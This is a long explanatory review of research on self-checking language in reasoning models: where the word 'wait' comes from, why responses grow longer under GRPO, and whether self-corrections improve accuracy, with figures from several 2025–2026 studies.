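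DeepSeek's account of its data makes it plausible that the model learned to use reflective words before reinforcement learning, from examples in its pretraining data. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* says that the company pretrained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text. But some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek concluded from the amount of mathematics and code in the data that the model had seen a significant volume of reasoning traces.

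### Why responses get longer

Several of the small-scale projects also treated a sudden growth in response length as a sign of the aha moment. Length typically fell at first and then surged, which looked like a model discovering the value of reflection. Liu and colleagues reproduced this pattern on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and gave each response one of three rewards:

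| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| The answer can't be read because of its format | 0 |
| Correct format, wrong answer | 0.1 |
| Correct format, right answer | 1 |

The format reward is much easier to earn. Until step 88, the model mostly learned to finish within the token limit and put its answer in the right place. Long, unfinished responses became less common, so the average length dropped sharply. From step 88, the model got better at earning the larger reward. Countdown requires trying one combination after another, so responses with more attempts were more often right, and length rose again. Reflections that achieved nothing also became more common, which made responses even longer. Length therefore stopped falling and began to rise at step 88 because of the order in which the model learned to earn the two rewards. The base model was already making repeated attempts before training.

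Response length can also change without a matching change in the number of reflective words. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on 8,000 MATH problems, length fell for about 1,700 gradient updates and then began to rise, but the number of reflective phrases did not consistently rise and fall with it.

The training algorithm can lengthen responses as well. DeepSeek used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and compares their rewards. The advantage of an answer, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

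A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

where r is the reward of that answer. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

The form of GRPO that Liu and colleagues analyse divides an answer's contribution by its length. A wrong answer of 500 tokens therefore receives a penalty of about 0.0012 per token, and one of 5,000 tokens receives a tenth of that. Training thus penalises wrong answers less when they are long, and it also favours short right answers over long ones. In their experiments, removing the division stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer. They suggest that the same bias contributed to the growth in R1-Zero's responses, but they did not retrain R1-Zero to test this.

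*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a much larger project, found that responses grew longer in a way that had little to do with the difficulty of the questions. Even on easy questions that the model already answered correctly on the first attempt, its responses kept growing as training went on. In a smaller model, responses were nearly twice as long with a limit of 32,000 tokens as with a limit of 16,000, with only a marginal gain in reward. This makes the doubling of R1-Zero's length limit a more credible explanation for some of what happened to that model after step 8,200, although the two projects used different models and training methods.

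### Tracing "wait" through 120 models

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou and colleagues, October 2026) is the most thorough attempt to find out where models' use of "wait" comes from. It covers 120 released or finished models, plus checkpoints from several training runs. The researchers sampled solutions to MATH-500 problems from each and counted how often "wait" appeared, in any spelling, per thousand tokens, so that longer responses wouldn't automatically score higher. Counting per response or per word ranks the models in the same order.

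They then grouped the main models by how their developers had trained them:

| Training route | Models that write "wait" | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL from a base without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base that writes the word | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that writes the word | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |
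| Base model not released | 4 of 4 | 4.24 |

The first row is the main result. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by a median of 42.9 percentage points, while "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of the 18 runs. Other openers such as "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" didn't replace it. In the researchers' own runs on Qwen2.5-Math, "however" accounted for nearly all uses of the sentence openers on their list. The result also held on five further benchmarks, where a zero-RL model trained from Qwen2.5-7B wrote "wait" at most three times on each.

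The gain in accuracy is partly due to prompt format. The base model Qwen3-4B scored 41.2% under one run's prompt and 71.2% under another's. A model that starts with an unsuitable prompt can gain many points by learning to present its answer properly, without changing how it reasons. But even the run that started at 71.2% gained 7.8 points, and several Qwen2.5 runs that started above 40% gained about 30 points without adopting the word.

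The choice of runs has little effect on the result. After their first results for models outside the Qwen family fell far short of the published accuracy, Kou and colleagues decided to count a released run only if they could reproduce at least half its published score and fewer than 20% of its responses hit the length limit. Without this rule, the result is 22 of 23 runs instead of 17 of 18.

A more serious limitation is that 14 of the 18 runs started from Qwen2.5 models, so the runs are far from independent. The three that started from Qwen3 models look different. One is General-Reasoner, the exception described earlier, in which most uses of "wait" open a correction, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." The same recipe applied to the larger Qwen3-14B reached 0.04 uses per thousand tokens, just under the study's threshold of 0.05. The researchers' own run from Qwen3-4B rose from 0.02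 to 0.08 at steps 100 and 200, then fell back to 0.03 by step 400. It counts as a run without the word, but it would have exceeded the threshold if training had stopped at step 200.

Reinforcement learning therefore seems to bring out "wait" more readily in Qwen3 than in Qwen2.5. Qwen3's developers describe a pretraining stage with more science, code, reasoning and synthetic data. It is unclear whether that stage included reasoning traces, so it is still a guess that these base models already had a latent tendency to write "wait".

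Fine-tuning on reasoning traces had a much larger effect. The clearest comparison is among four models descended from Qwen2.5-32B, which hardly ever writes "wait". Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO, both trained by zero-RL, still hardly ever write it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, fine-tuned on R1's traces, writes it 3.25 times per thousand tokens. QwQ, trained with reinforcement learning from a fine-tuned checkpoint, writes it 4.42 times. Open-Reasoner-Zero, R1-Distill and QwQ all score between 89% and 92% on MATH-500, so neither the base model nor the final accuracy explains the difference.

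The one fine-tuned model that did not adopt "wait" is OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B. It opens sentences with "but" 98.3 times per thousand tokens and with "perhaps" 28.1 times, but uses "wait" only 0.2 times. This fits the idea that models copy the habits of the traces they learn from. The model's classification also depends on the cut-off. Kou and colleagues require 0.5 uses per thousand tokens before they count a fine-tuned model as having adopted the word, ten times their threshold for zero-RL. The contrast between fine-tuning and zero-RL holds if either threshold is applied to both. At 0.05, all 14 fine-tuned models would count, and at 0.5, none of the 18 zero-RL runs would.

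### When the word entered OLMo-3

Among OLMo-3's released checkpoints, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote "wait" 0.03 times per thousand tokens near the middle of pretraining and 0.04 times at the end. After mid-training, the rate was 4.03, about a hundred times higher. The developers had included reasoning traces in the mid-training data, partly to prepare the model for reinforcement learning.

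Kou and colleagues tested only one mid-training checkpoint, after 47,700 steps, so the hundredfold increase within this stage may have been gradual. The reasoning traces are the obvious cause, although the model's MATH-500 score also rose steeply in this stage and nearly everything about its answers changed.

A panel of human readers found that many of the counted words weren't signs of reflection. They read 27 uses of "wait" from the pretraining checkpoints and 27 from mid-training, and judged two of the pretraining uses and 15 of the mid-training uses to be reflective. If these shares are representative, reflective uses rose from about 0.003 to 2.2 per thousand tokens. That is an even larger proportional increase than in the raw count, but the samples are small and the pretraining estimate rests on only two reflective uses.

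Other base models now resemble OLMo-3 in this respect. MiMo-7B and SmolLM3-3B, whose developers also used reasoning data before fine-tuning, write "wait" 4.95 and 4.18 times per thousand tokens as base models. The four Qwen3.5 base models the study tested write it 0.93 to 1.96 times per thousand tokens. Because all these models already write "wait", zero-RL on any of them is not a clean test of whether reinforcement learning can produce the word.

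### What reinforcement learning does to an inherited word

When a base model already writes "wait", reinforcement learning can make the word much more frequent. In the released zero-RL run from OLMo-3, the rate rose from 4.9 to a peak of 17.0 uses per thousand tokens at step 1,900, then fell to 12.4 in the final model. A zero-RL run from MiMo-7B raised it from 4.95 to 6.62. This can happen partly because GRPO gives every token of a successful answer the same credit, so it reinforces a "wait" that led nowhere as much as one that led to a useful check.

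Training does not always increase the rate of reflective words. Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO and compared it with the released run at the same point. The released run's rate was 1.58 times that of the base. Theirs was 0.81 times, or 0.93 times among responses that finished within the length limit. This version had no KL penalty, a term that discourages the model from drifting too far from its starting point. A version with a small penalty gave 0.97 times the base rate overall and 1.13 times among finished responses, which was inconclusive under their criteria. The released run differs from theirs in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible. It also covers only the first 400 steps, well before the released run reached its peak.

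The same recipe even removed the word from a small model that had learned it by fine-tuning. Where reinforcement learning followed extensive fine-tuning on traces, the rate hardly changed. In the OLMo-3 Think models, it went from 3.9 to 4.5 at 7 billion parameters and from 4.5 to 4.2 at 32 billion. Someone who looked only at these models would conclude that reinforcement learning has little effect on self-checking language, which is the opposite of what the released zero-RL run suggests.

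The word also changed form during the zero-RL run. At the start, 88.9% of uses were written "Wait," with a capital and a comma. By the end, only 37.5% were, and most of the drop came between steps 1,000 and 1,900. Repetitions such as "Wait, wait" became almost twice as common. In this one run, the model's style changed fairly sharply well after it had acquired the word.

### A trillion-parameter run

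The largest models in the provenance study have 32 billion parameters. The main evidence that larger models behave differently comes from a July 2026 report by Tang and colleagues, which describes zero-RL on Ling-2.5-1T-Base, a model with a trillion parameters. The first stage of the project used only reinforcement learning, and after 3,600 steps the model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024. Later stages fine-tuned the base model on shortened versions of the model's own answers.

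The report lists self-verification among five behaviours that arose spontaneously. Its evidence is an example trace in which the model calculated the volume of liquid in a partly filled horizontal cylindrical tank, compared its result with a known formula, and wrote "Wait" before re-examining its integration. The methods agreed, so it kept its answer. This is a real check by a second method, but one trace doesn't show how often such checks occur or when in training they became common. As Kou and colleagues note, the report also omits how often the base model wrote "wait". It describes the base model as rarely producing step-by-step derivations, but gives no count of its reflective words to compare with the trained model's.

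A comparison with a smaller model is more suggestive. Tang and colleagues say they needed a specially designed reward to get self-verification from a 104-billion-parameter model, whereas the trillion-parameter model developed it without one. Scale may make self-checking easier to learn through reinforcement learning, or it may equally make the behaviour more frequent in the base model. Telling which would require the base rates, which are missing.

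The report also describes a "discovery" phase followed by a "sharpening" phase, terms that refer to solved problems, not self-checking. Tang and colleagues measured pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is right, and pass@1024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 is. Both rose early in training, then pass@1024 levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. The researchers interpret this as the model first discovering new ways of reasoning and then learning to use them reliably.

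The first half of this interpretation depends on what counts as new. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, pass@1024 is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰²⁴:

| Chance of success per attempt | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | more than 99.9% |

A rise from 10% to 64% can look like the discovery of a solution when training has only made a very rare solution ten times as likely. Likewise, whether "wait" looks new or amplified depends on how hard one searches the base model. Tang and colleagues themselves describe the discovered patterns as dormant since pretraining, and say that reinforcement learning can't supply mathematical concepts missing from the pretraining data.

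Tang and colleagues also attribute some of the model's language to inheritance. During difficult problems, the model wrote things like "I might have a brain fart here", and they suspect that it learned such remarks from internet forums. The largest zero-RL run and the provenance study are therefore closer on the origin of the words than their headlines suggest. The remaining disagreement is about whether reinforcement learning at this scale creates the practice of checking, and *Ring-Zero* has no measurements that would settle it.

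### What the choice of count changes

Counts are easy to produce and repeat, and they don't depend on a judge's interpretation of a passage. They work well for narrow claims. The 17 zero-RL runs show that large gains in mathematical accuracy don't require the word "wait", and the OLMo-3 stages show that mid-training can introduce it. But the size of an increase in the count, and sometimes whether there is one, depends on choices that can seem like technical details.

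The measured increase depends on which words are counted. Kou and colleagues applied several word lists to the same OLMo-3 zero-RL run. From the base model to the last checkpoint, "wait" became about 2.5 times as frequent, DeepSeek's ten words 1.9 times, and the words on a list from another project, SimpleRL-Zoo, 5.6 times. The 5- to 7-fold rise in R1-Zero is therefore hard to compare with other figures, even before accounting for response length.

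Sampling temperature affects these counts even more. Temperatures of 1.0 and 0.6 are both in common use. At 1.0, the final OLMo-3 model wrote "wait" about 2.5 times as often as its base. At 0.6, it wrote the word 15 times as often (76.5 times per thousand tokens, against 5.1 for the base), and more of its responses reached the length limit.

The prompt can almost eliminate the word. The OLMo-3 base wrote "wait" 4.62 times per thousand tokens on grade-school word problems, but only 0.03 times on a science test whose prompt contained five worked examples. The study's threshold would classify OLMo-3 as a base model that lacks the word if applied to the second result. The science questions may account for some of the difference, but OLMo-3's Think model still wrote the word more than once per thousand tokens on the same questions with the same prompt. A base model that never writes "wait" in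 one experiment may therefore write it often in another, so any claim that a behaviour was absent before reinforcement learning calls for caution.

Even a well-normalised count can rise without any increase in checking. Kou and colleagues looked at one problem that the OLMo-3 base, an intermediate checkpoint and the final zero-RL model all solved. The solutions were broadly similar in length, at about 2,000 to 2,800 tokens, but contained "wait" 10, 16 and 36 times respectively. The base model used the word to question a result, as in "Wait, is that correct?" The final model also used it to restate values that were already right, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

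## Whether self-checks improve the answer

A reflective phrase shows at most that a model has started to check its work. Liu and colleagues found four outcomes of such checks in responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model. Sometimes the model confirmed a right answer, and sometimes it corrected a wrong one. In other responses it changed a right answer to a wrong one, for example from x = 12 to x = 4, or kept rechecking and never reached a valid answer. Liu and colleagues call reflections with either of these last two outcomes superficial.

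In the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most reflective phrases appeared in responses with wrong final answers. This is weak evidence about whether reflection helps, because the model gets most problems wrong anyway. Liu and colleagues later found that it solved 33% of MATH-500 with the same prompt format, so about two thirds of the phrases would appear in wrong responses even if reflection had no connection with accuracy. A response that keeps returning to the same steps also adds many phrases to the count.

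Their test of DeepSeek-R1-Zero is fairer because it compares responses to the same question. They sampled 100 responses to each question that had prompted some reflection, then compared the accuracy of responses with and without it. The reflective responses were more accurate for slightly over half of the questions and no more accurate for the rest. The rest would include any question that the model always answers correctly, since reflection could not raise accuracy there.

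Whether checking pays overall depends on how often each outcome occurs. Suppose a model has the right answer a fraction a of the time before it checks. If the check corrects a wrong answer with probability c and spoils a right one with probability s, accuracy changes by

(1 − a) × c − a × s.

The same self-checking habit can help a weak model and harm a strong one. A model that is right 30% of the time gains from a check that corrects wrong answers and spoils right ones at equal rates, because it has more wrong answers to correct than right ones to spoil. A model that is right 90% of the time gains only if the check corrects wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

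### Changes of course in a million traces

In the largest study of this question, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) followed models through reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model separately on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, and tested it every 50 steps from the start to step 950. Each test used 500 MATH-500 problems, 130 crossword clues or 500 Rush Hour puzzles, with eight responses to each item at each of four temperatures. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on mathematics for 500 steps. In total, they collected about 1.04 million traces.

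They looked for what they call reasoning shifts. A trace counted only if it contained a cue such as "wait", "actually" or "instead" and GPT-4o judged that the model had then materially revised its plan. This is much narrower than self-checking, because it excludes checks that confirm a result. The instructions for human labellers also excluded small arithmetic fixes, so the correction of 398 to 408 in the pencil problem would probably not count. The method also misses changes of plan made without a cue. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human labellers on 18 of 20 traces, although pairs of humans agreed with each other only 70% of the time.

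An "aha" moment had to meet a stricter definition. It belongs to a particular problem at a particular checkpoint, and it has three conditions:

1. Every earlier checkpoint had nearly always failed the problem.
2. Every earlier checkpoint had rarely or never changed course on it.
3. At this checkpoint, the traces with a shift are right more often than all the traces taken together.

In one printed example, from step 850, the model had to minimise 1/a + 1/b + 4/c + 16/d for positive numbers that add up to 1. After its first approach gave an infinite value, it wrote that this did not yield a finite minimum, switched to a standard inequality between averages, and correctly answered 64. This was the only one of eight traces with a shift and also the only one with the right answer. But with one shift and one right answer among eight traces, both would occur in the same trace one time in eight by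 chance.

Across the three domains, the detector for these moments flagged 1.79% of samples, and even that may be too high. In mathematics at the highest temperature, only about 2% of the flagged traces were right. The third condition requires at least one of the eight or fewer shifted traces to be right, so this figure should be at least 12.5%. The researchers apparently did not enforce that condition in this comparison. Their conclusion that such moments are rare still holds, because a looser definition can only find more of them, but the accuracy of the flagged traces can't show whether these moments improve the answer.

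Ordinary shifts occurred in 6.31% of all traces. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, traces with a shift were right 2.57% of the time and the others 16.44%. This comparison is misleading, because about 83% of that model's shifts came from Rush Hour, which it almost never solved with or without them. The results for mathematics are more useful:

| Model | Right, with a shift | Right, without | Difference (points) | Difference after controls (points) |
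|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.4% | 32.7% | −18.4 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.2% | 66.1% | −37.9 | −8.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 28.2% | 45.7% | −17.6 | −5.3 |

On crosswords, by contrast, traces with a shift were right more often than the others (20.1% versus 9.6%), but the advantage shrank to about 3 points after controls and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The advantage was largest at temperature zero, where the eight responses to a clue should be nearly identical, so the 200 or so shifted traces there may amount to only about 25 separate cases.

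d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found no point in training at which shifts began to help, nor did shifts become more frequent. The evidence for the first claim is a plot in which the difference in accuracy stays near zero or below it across the checkpoints. Their regression doesn't test the claim, because it includes the training step only as a control and so estimates one average effect for the whole run. An appendix repeats the analysis at three lower temperatures, but the "marginal effects" it reports equal the uncontrolled difference multiplied by the share of traces with a shift. They seem not to control for anything.

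The paper also gives inconsistent shift rates for DeepSeek-R1. The main text reports a rate of 0.00% to 0.25% on MATH-500 and says there were too few shifts for stable estimates. The tables give 4.70% to 5.17% for the same test, or about 200 traces at each temperature, and the appendix text matches them. The lower range is probably left over from an earlier version. According to the tables, R1 was right in 17% to 25% of traces with a shift and 53% to 56% of traces without one.

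Those accuracies are surprisingly low and should be read with caution. Kou and colleagues measured about 90% on the same problems for a 32-billion-parameter model that was only trained to imitate R1's traces. The likely reason for the gap is that the mathematics prompt included a hard limit of 750 tokens, or roughly 3,000 characters. When Liu and colleagues let R1-Zero answer MATH questions at length, its right answers averaged about 5,000 characters and its wrong ones about 8,200. The test on R1 therefore shows how it behaves with much less space than it has in ordinary use.

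### Cause or symptom

Changing course may not itself cause the lower accuracy, since models may change course mainly on problems they are already failing. The controls in the table partly address this objection. The regression uses problem fixed effects, so it gives each problem its own baseline accuracy and compares only traces on the same problem. For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference falls from 37.9 points to 8.3. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second is an average that includes problems the model always or never solves. But the drop suggests that much of the original difference came from the problems on which the model changed course.

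Fixed effects can't remove differences between attempts at the same problem. In a hypothetical set of 100 attempts at one problem, the working goes smoothly in 80, and 64 of those end with the right answer. In the other 20, the model runs into a contradiction and changes course, and six end with the right answer. Only one would have if the model had continued as before. Attempts with a change of course are then right 30% of the time, and the others 80%. The regression would estimate that changing course lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points, even though it raised the number of right answers from 65 to 70.

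The definition of a shift makes this problem worse, because a shift involves rejecting an earlier plan, which a model is unlikely to do unless something has gone wrong. The length limit probably adds to the problem, since a model that switches methods after 500 tokens has only 250 left and may run out before it finishes.

One result in the study fits this explanation. The researchers measured each trace's entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, and separated out the most uncertain fifth of traces. In mathematics, shifts were associated with a loss of 22.9 points among the more confident traces and 7.4 points among the uncertain ones. After controls, the uncertain group showed no detectable effect. If entropy is a rough sign of an attempt in trouble, comparing troubled attempts with each other removes most of the apparent harm but doesn't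 reveal a benefit.

These results may also be a poor guide to stronger models. In 950 steps of training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 31% to 35% in mathematics and from 7.7% to 10% on crosswords. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained about eleven times as long and improved far more. The study is good evidence that a short training run with a tight limit on output length does not make changes of course useful. It could not have detected a benefit that appears only late in a long run.

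### Telling a model to reconsider

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also ran an experiment that avoids the problem of troubled attempts, because they decided when the model would reconsider. After each ordinary response, they queried the model again with the same settings and added "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." In mathematics, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, a gain of 8.41 points. On crosswords the gain was 0.45 points, and on Rush Hour almost nothing.

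The abstract says that triggered reconsideration "reliably improves accuracy", but Llama 3.1-8B got worse. The counts of answers that changed show why the models differ:

| Model | Right at first | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 23% | 23% | +8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 34% | 17% | +6.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44% | 22% | 37% | −4.2 |

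The smallest model changed wrong answers to right ones at the same rate as it changed right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy rose only because it began with twice as many wrong answers as right ones, and a model with the same rates that began above 50% would have lost accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B did distinguish right answers from wrong ones, correcting wrong answers at twice the rate at which it spoiled right ones. Llama spoiled right answers at a higher rate than it corrected wrong ones.

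Even the gains may not come from checking. The cue asks the model to reason step by step as well as to reconsider, and the second query gives it another full response in which to reason. Testing a neutral cue of similar length would show how much of the gain remains without any mention of a mistake.

The paper recommends triggering reconsideration when the model is uncertain. In mathematics, the smallest model gained 15.4 points on the most uncertain fifth of its responses and 5.8 on the rest. But it had more room to improve on the uncertain responses, since only 19.7% of them were initially right. When the researchers controlled for the problem and the result of the first attempt, uncertainty had almost no relation to success on the second. A smaller test with three other cues found a strong relation, so it is still unclear whether the two are related.

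### What models do after their first answer

Researchers can also avoid the problem by comparing a model's answer before and after its checks within a single trace. Kang and colleagues did this for eight reasoning models of 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 3,427 responses from each. A language model marked every line that gave a candidate answer, and human readers accepted 94% of a sample of these marks.

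All eight models' final answers were more accurate than their first ones, by 1.4 to 3.5 points, so each model corrected more wrong answers than it spoiled right ones. However, the text after the first answer took up a large share of the tokens, from 16.8% to 47.8%. Models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, even though one would expect checks to find more mistakes on the hard ones.

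Even when self-checks add only a few points of accuracy, they can remove a large share of the remaining errors. In a separate experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as it wrote a candidate answer. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. On MATH-500 it fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, so the error rate more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%. On the 2025 AIME competition it fell from 70.8% to 65.0%. The detector may sometimes have stopped the model before it had a real answer, so the lost checks may not account for the whole drop.

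These measurements also leave out every check that comes before the first full answer. In the pencil problem, the model corrected 398 before it had reached any answer for the number of pencils remaining. Kang and colleagues would count that correction as part of a successful first try. Checks in the middle of a solution could therefore still help a lot, even if the first try matters most, as they found.

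Liu and colleagues proposed that reinforcement learning turns superficial reflection into effective reflection. In the two pairs of models that Kang and colleagues compared, this training raised the accuracy of the first answer by 7.7 and 4.6 points, but the contribution of later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. This small growth is not clear evidence against the proposal, because better first answers leave fewer mistakes to correct. If later reflection still contributes the same amount, the model is correcting a slightly larger share of its mistakes. Training may also have improved the checks that the model makes before its first answer, which would appear in the results as better first answers.

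Rechecking a correct answer sometimes leads a model to a wrong one. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, calls this an "Oops Moment" and describes it as prevalent in a zero-RL run from Qwen2.5-32B. In one response, the model reached the right result, then wrote "Wait, let me double check...", brought in irrelevant conditions about "non-isomorphic cycle graphs" and gave a wrong final answer of 15. In another, its reasoning was correct until it wrote "However, re-examining the problem...". Training on final answers discourages the whole response in such cases, not the recheck specifically.

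*Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports that removing checks selectively works better than removing them all, as expected if some checks help and others waste space or do damage. Suppressing every recheck shortened traces by 11% to 13% and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points. A selective method used records of how earlier checks had turned out to predict which new ones would be useless, and suppressed only those. It shortened traces by about 9% on average and raised accuracy by 0.48 points for Qwen3-8B and 0.57 for QwQ-32B. These gains are too small to show that the removed checks were harmful, but the checks evidently weren't needed. The drop in accuracy from suppressing every recheck is among the better evidence that checking causes some right answers, because the researchers removed the checks directly, though part of the drop could come from forcing a model to write in an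 unfamiliar way.

### Self-correction in models trained to reason

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, which found a higher recovery rate when traces with a failure also contained self-correction, reports the most favourable association between self-correction and correct answers. It sampled eight responses from Qwen3-4B to each of 250 MATH-500 problems and compared responses to the same problem. Responses with self-correction were right 26.7 percentage points more often in the version trained to reason at length and 7.8 points more often in the ordinary instruction-tuned version. The corresponding differences for vision-language models were 15.3 and 6.2 points.

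This comparison has the same structure as the fixed-effects regression in *The Illusion of Insight*, but the effect has the opposite sign. Differences between the models probably explain some of the disagreement, since Qwen3-4B had learned to write long traces and had room to finish a second attempt. The definitions also differ. Self-correction here includes revising any earlier step or claim, so a small arithmetic fix counts.

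Another possible explanation is that the judge in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, GPT-4o, received the right answer along with each trace. A judge that knows a response ended right may be more willing to call a revision a correction. In *The Illusion of Insight*, the prompt for labelling shifts contained only the problem and the trace. Relabelling the same traces with the answer hidden would be an inexpensive way to find out how much knowing the answer affects the labels.

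The same flaw weakens the paper's main claim, that training amplifies behaviours other than those most closely tied to correctness. The researchers measured what they call lift, the accuracy of traces with a behaviour minus the accuracy of traces without it. They compared this with how much more often reasoning models show the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Reasoning models | Comparison models | Lift in language models (points) |
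|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 |
| Trying out hypotheses | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 |
| Confidence that fits the reasoning | about equal | about equal | +79.6 |

The last row is hard to take at face value. Traces labeled as having well-fitted confidence were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. But a judge that has seen the right answer will naturally rate a confident wrong response as overconfident, so the label partly reflects whether the answer was right. The low ranking of expressed uncertainty is more believable. Comparing responses to the same problem brought its association close to zero in the reasoning model, which suggests that models express doubt mostly on hard problems.

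The benefit of self-correction also seems to shrink as models improve. Among vision-language models trained to reason, the gain on a visual mathematics test fell from 30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 at 32 billion. The largest model still corrected itself in 61.3% of responses. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, and more of their corrections may be to steps that don't affect the answer.

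After supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, and before any reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model corrected itself in 34.5% of responses. Those responses were right 16.4 percentage points more often than the others. Self-correction was therefore already linked to right answers when the model had only imitated examples. The instruction-tuned branch of the same model corrected itself in just 1.0% of responses, too few for a meaningful comparison.

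In theory, even a poor checker can improve a model's answers. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves, for a simplified task solved step by step, that checking raises accuracy as long as the rates of false rejection and false acceptance stay within certain bounds. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of a model's steps are right, and that its check accepts 70% of right steps and 40% of wrong ones. The model tries again whenever the check rejects a step. Out of 100 first attempts, it keeps 56 right steps and 8 wrong ones, so 87.5% of the steps it keeps are right. Over 20 steps, its chance of making no mistake rises from about 1% to about 7%.

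This calculation assumes that each new attempt is independent of the rejected one. But a language model still has its wrong step in context and may repeat the mistake. The advantage also depends on retrying without limit, which no model with a token budget can do.

### Judging answers and judging reasoning

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) tested whether models that get better at solving problems also get better at judging solutions, using nine models that all began as Qwen3-4B-Base. The researchers first fine-tuned the base model on 14 million examples. They then used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and agent tasks (using tools over several turns). They also trained one model on all five domains at once and combined the specialists in two ways. Each model judged whether its own solutions were right, seeing either the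 final answer alone or the whole reasoning trace.

Models that solved more problems were better at judging bare answers (a correlation of 0.63) but worse at judging whole traces (−0.53). These averages cover mathematics, coding, science and instruction following:

| Model | Judging the answer alone | Judging the whole reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning only | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 76.8 | 77.0 |
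| Reinforcement learning on agent tasks | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on all five domains | 73.9 | 58.1 |

The negative correlation comes from comparing nine finished models, not from following any model through training, and it depends heavily on two of them. In a recalculation from the published scores, leaving out the model trained on all five domains weakens it to about −0.35, and leaving out the agent model as well makes it weaker than −0.2. The positive correlation is hard to interpret if the score is simply the share of correct verdicts, because a model that approves everything would then score higher as more of its answers become right.

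Still, the fall from 83.3 to 58.1 is large, even though the model solved problems about as well as the best of the nine. Much of the fall comes from instruction following, where the score for judging whole traces dropped from 72.3 to 27.5. According to the researchers, a trace may state a plan, such as writing exactly three bullet points, and the judge approves the plan without noticing that the output breaks it. Agent training may have the opposite effect because the model must keep reading the results of its own actions.

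Results are better in mathematics. Most of the models judged their competition answers better when they could see the reasoning, and reinforcement learning on mathematics raised one model's score for judging whole traces from 91.8 to 93.8. But that model's score on science questions fell from 73.4 to 56.2, so a gain in checking mathematical work does not necessarily carry over to other subjects.

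## Training experiments that add or withhold self-checking

The checkpoints of a released model can't show which change in its training produced self-checking. For example, the word "wait" became more common during OLMo-3's mid-training. Reasoning traces in the training data are the obvious explanation, but nobody has tested it by training a second OLMo-3 without them.

In a training experiment, researchers copy one base model, train the copies on different examples, and then apply the same reinforcement learning to each. If the copies then differ more than repeated runs of the same training do, the examples caused the difference. Examples with self-checks usually differ from others in more than the checks. They tend to be longer, for instance, so a good experiment includes control examples of the same length without self-checks. Even a clean result shows only what can produce self-checking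 in the tested model, which is usually small, and not what produced it in a particular released model.

### Priming Llama with examples of backtracking

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with reinforcement learning for 250 steps on Countdown, the number puzzle described earlier. For example, a player can reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 by calculating (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models scored low at first, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

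To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini look for four behaviours in the models' responses:

| Behaviour | What the model does | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checks a result | "Let's verify this result by..." |
| Backtracking | Drops an approach after finding an error | "This approach won't work because..." |
| Subgoal setting | Breaks the problem into smaller steps | "To solve this, we first need to..." |
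| Backward chaining | Works back from the target | "To reach the target of 75, we need..." |

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than both Llama and Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than 20 times Qwen's size and still rarely backtracked. But Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't show that the behaviours made the difference.

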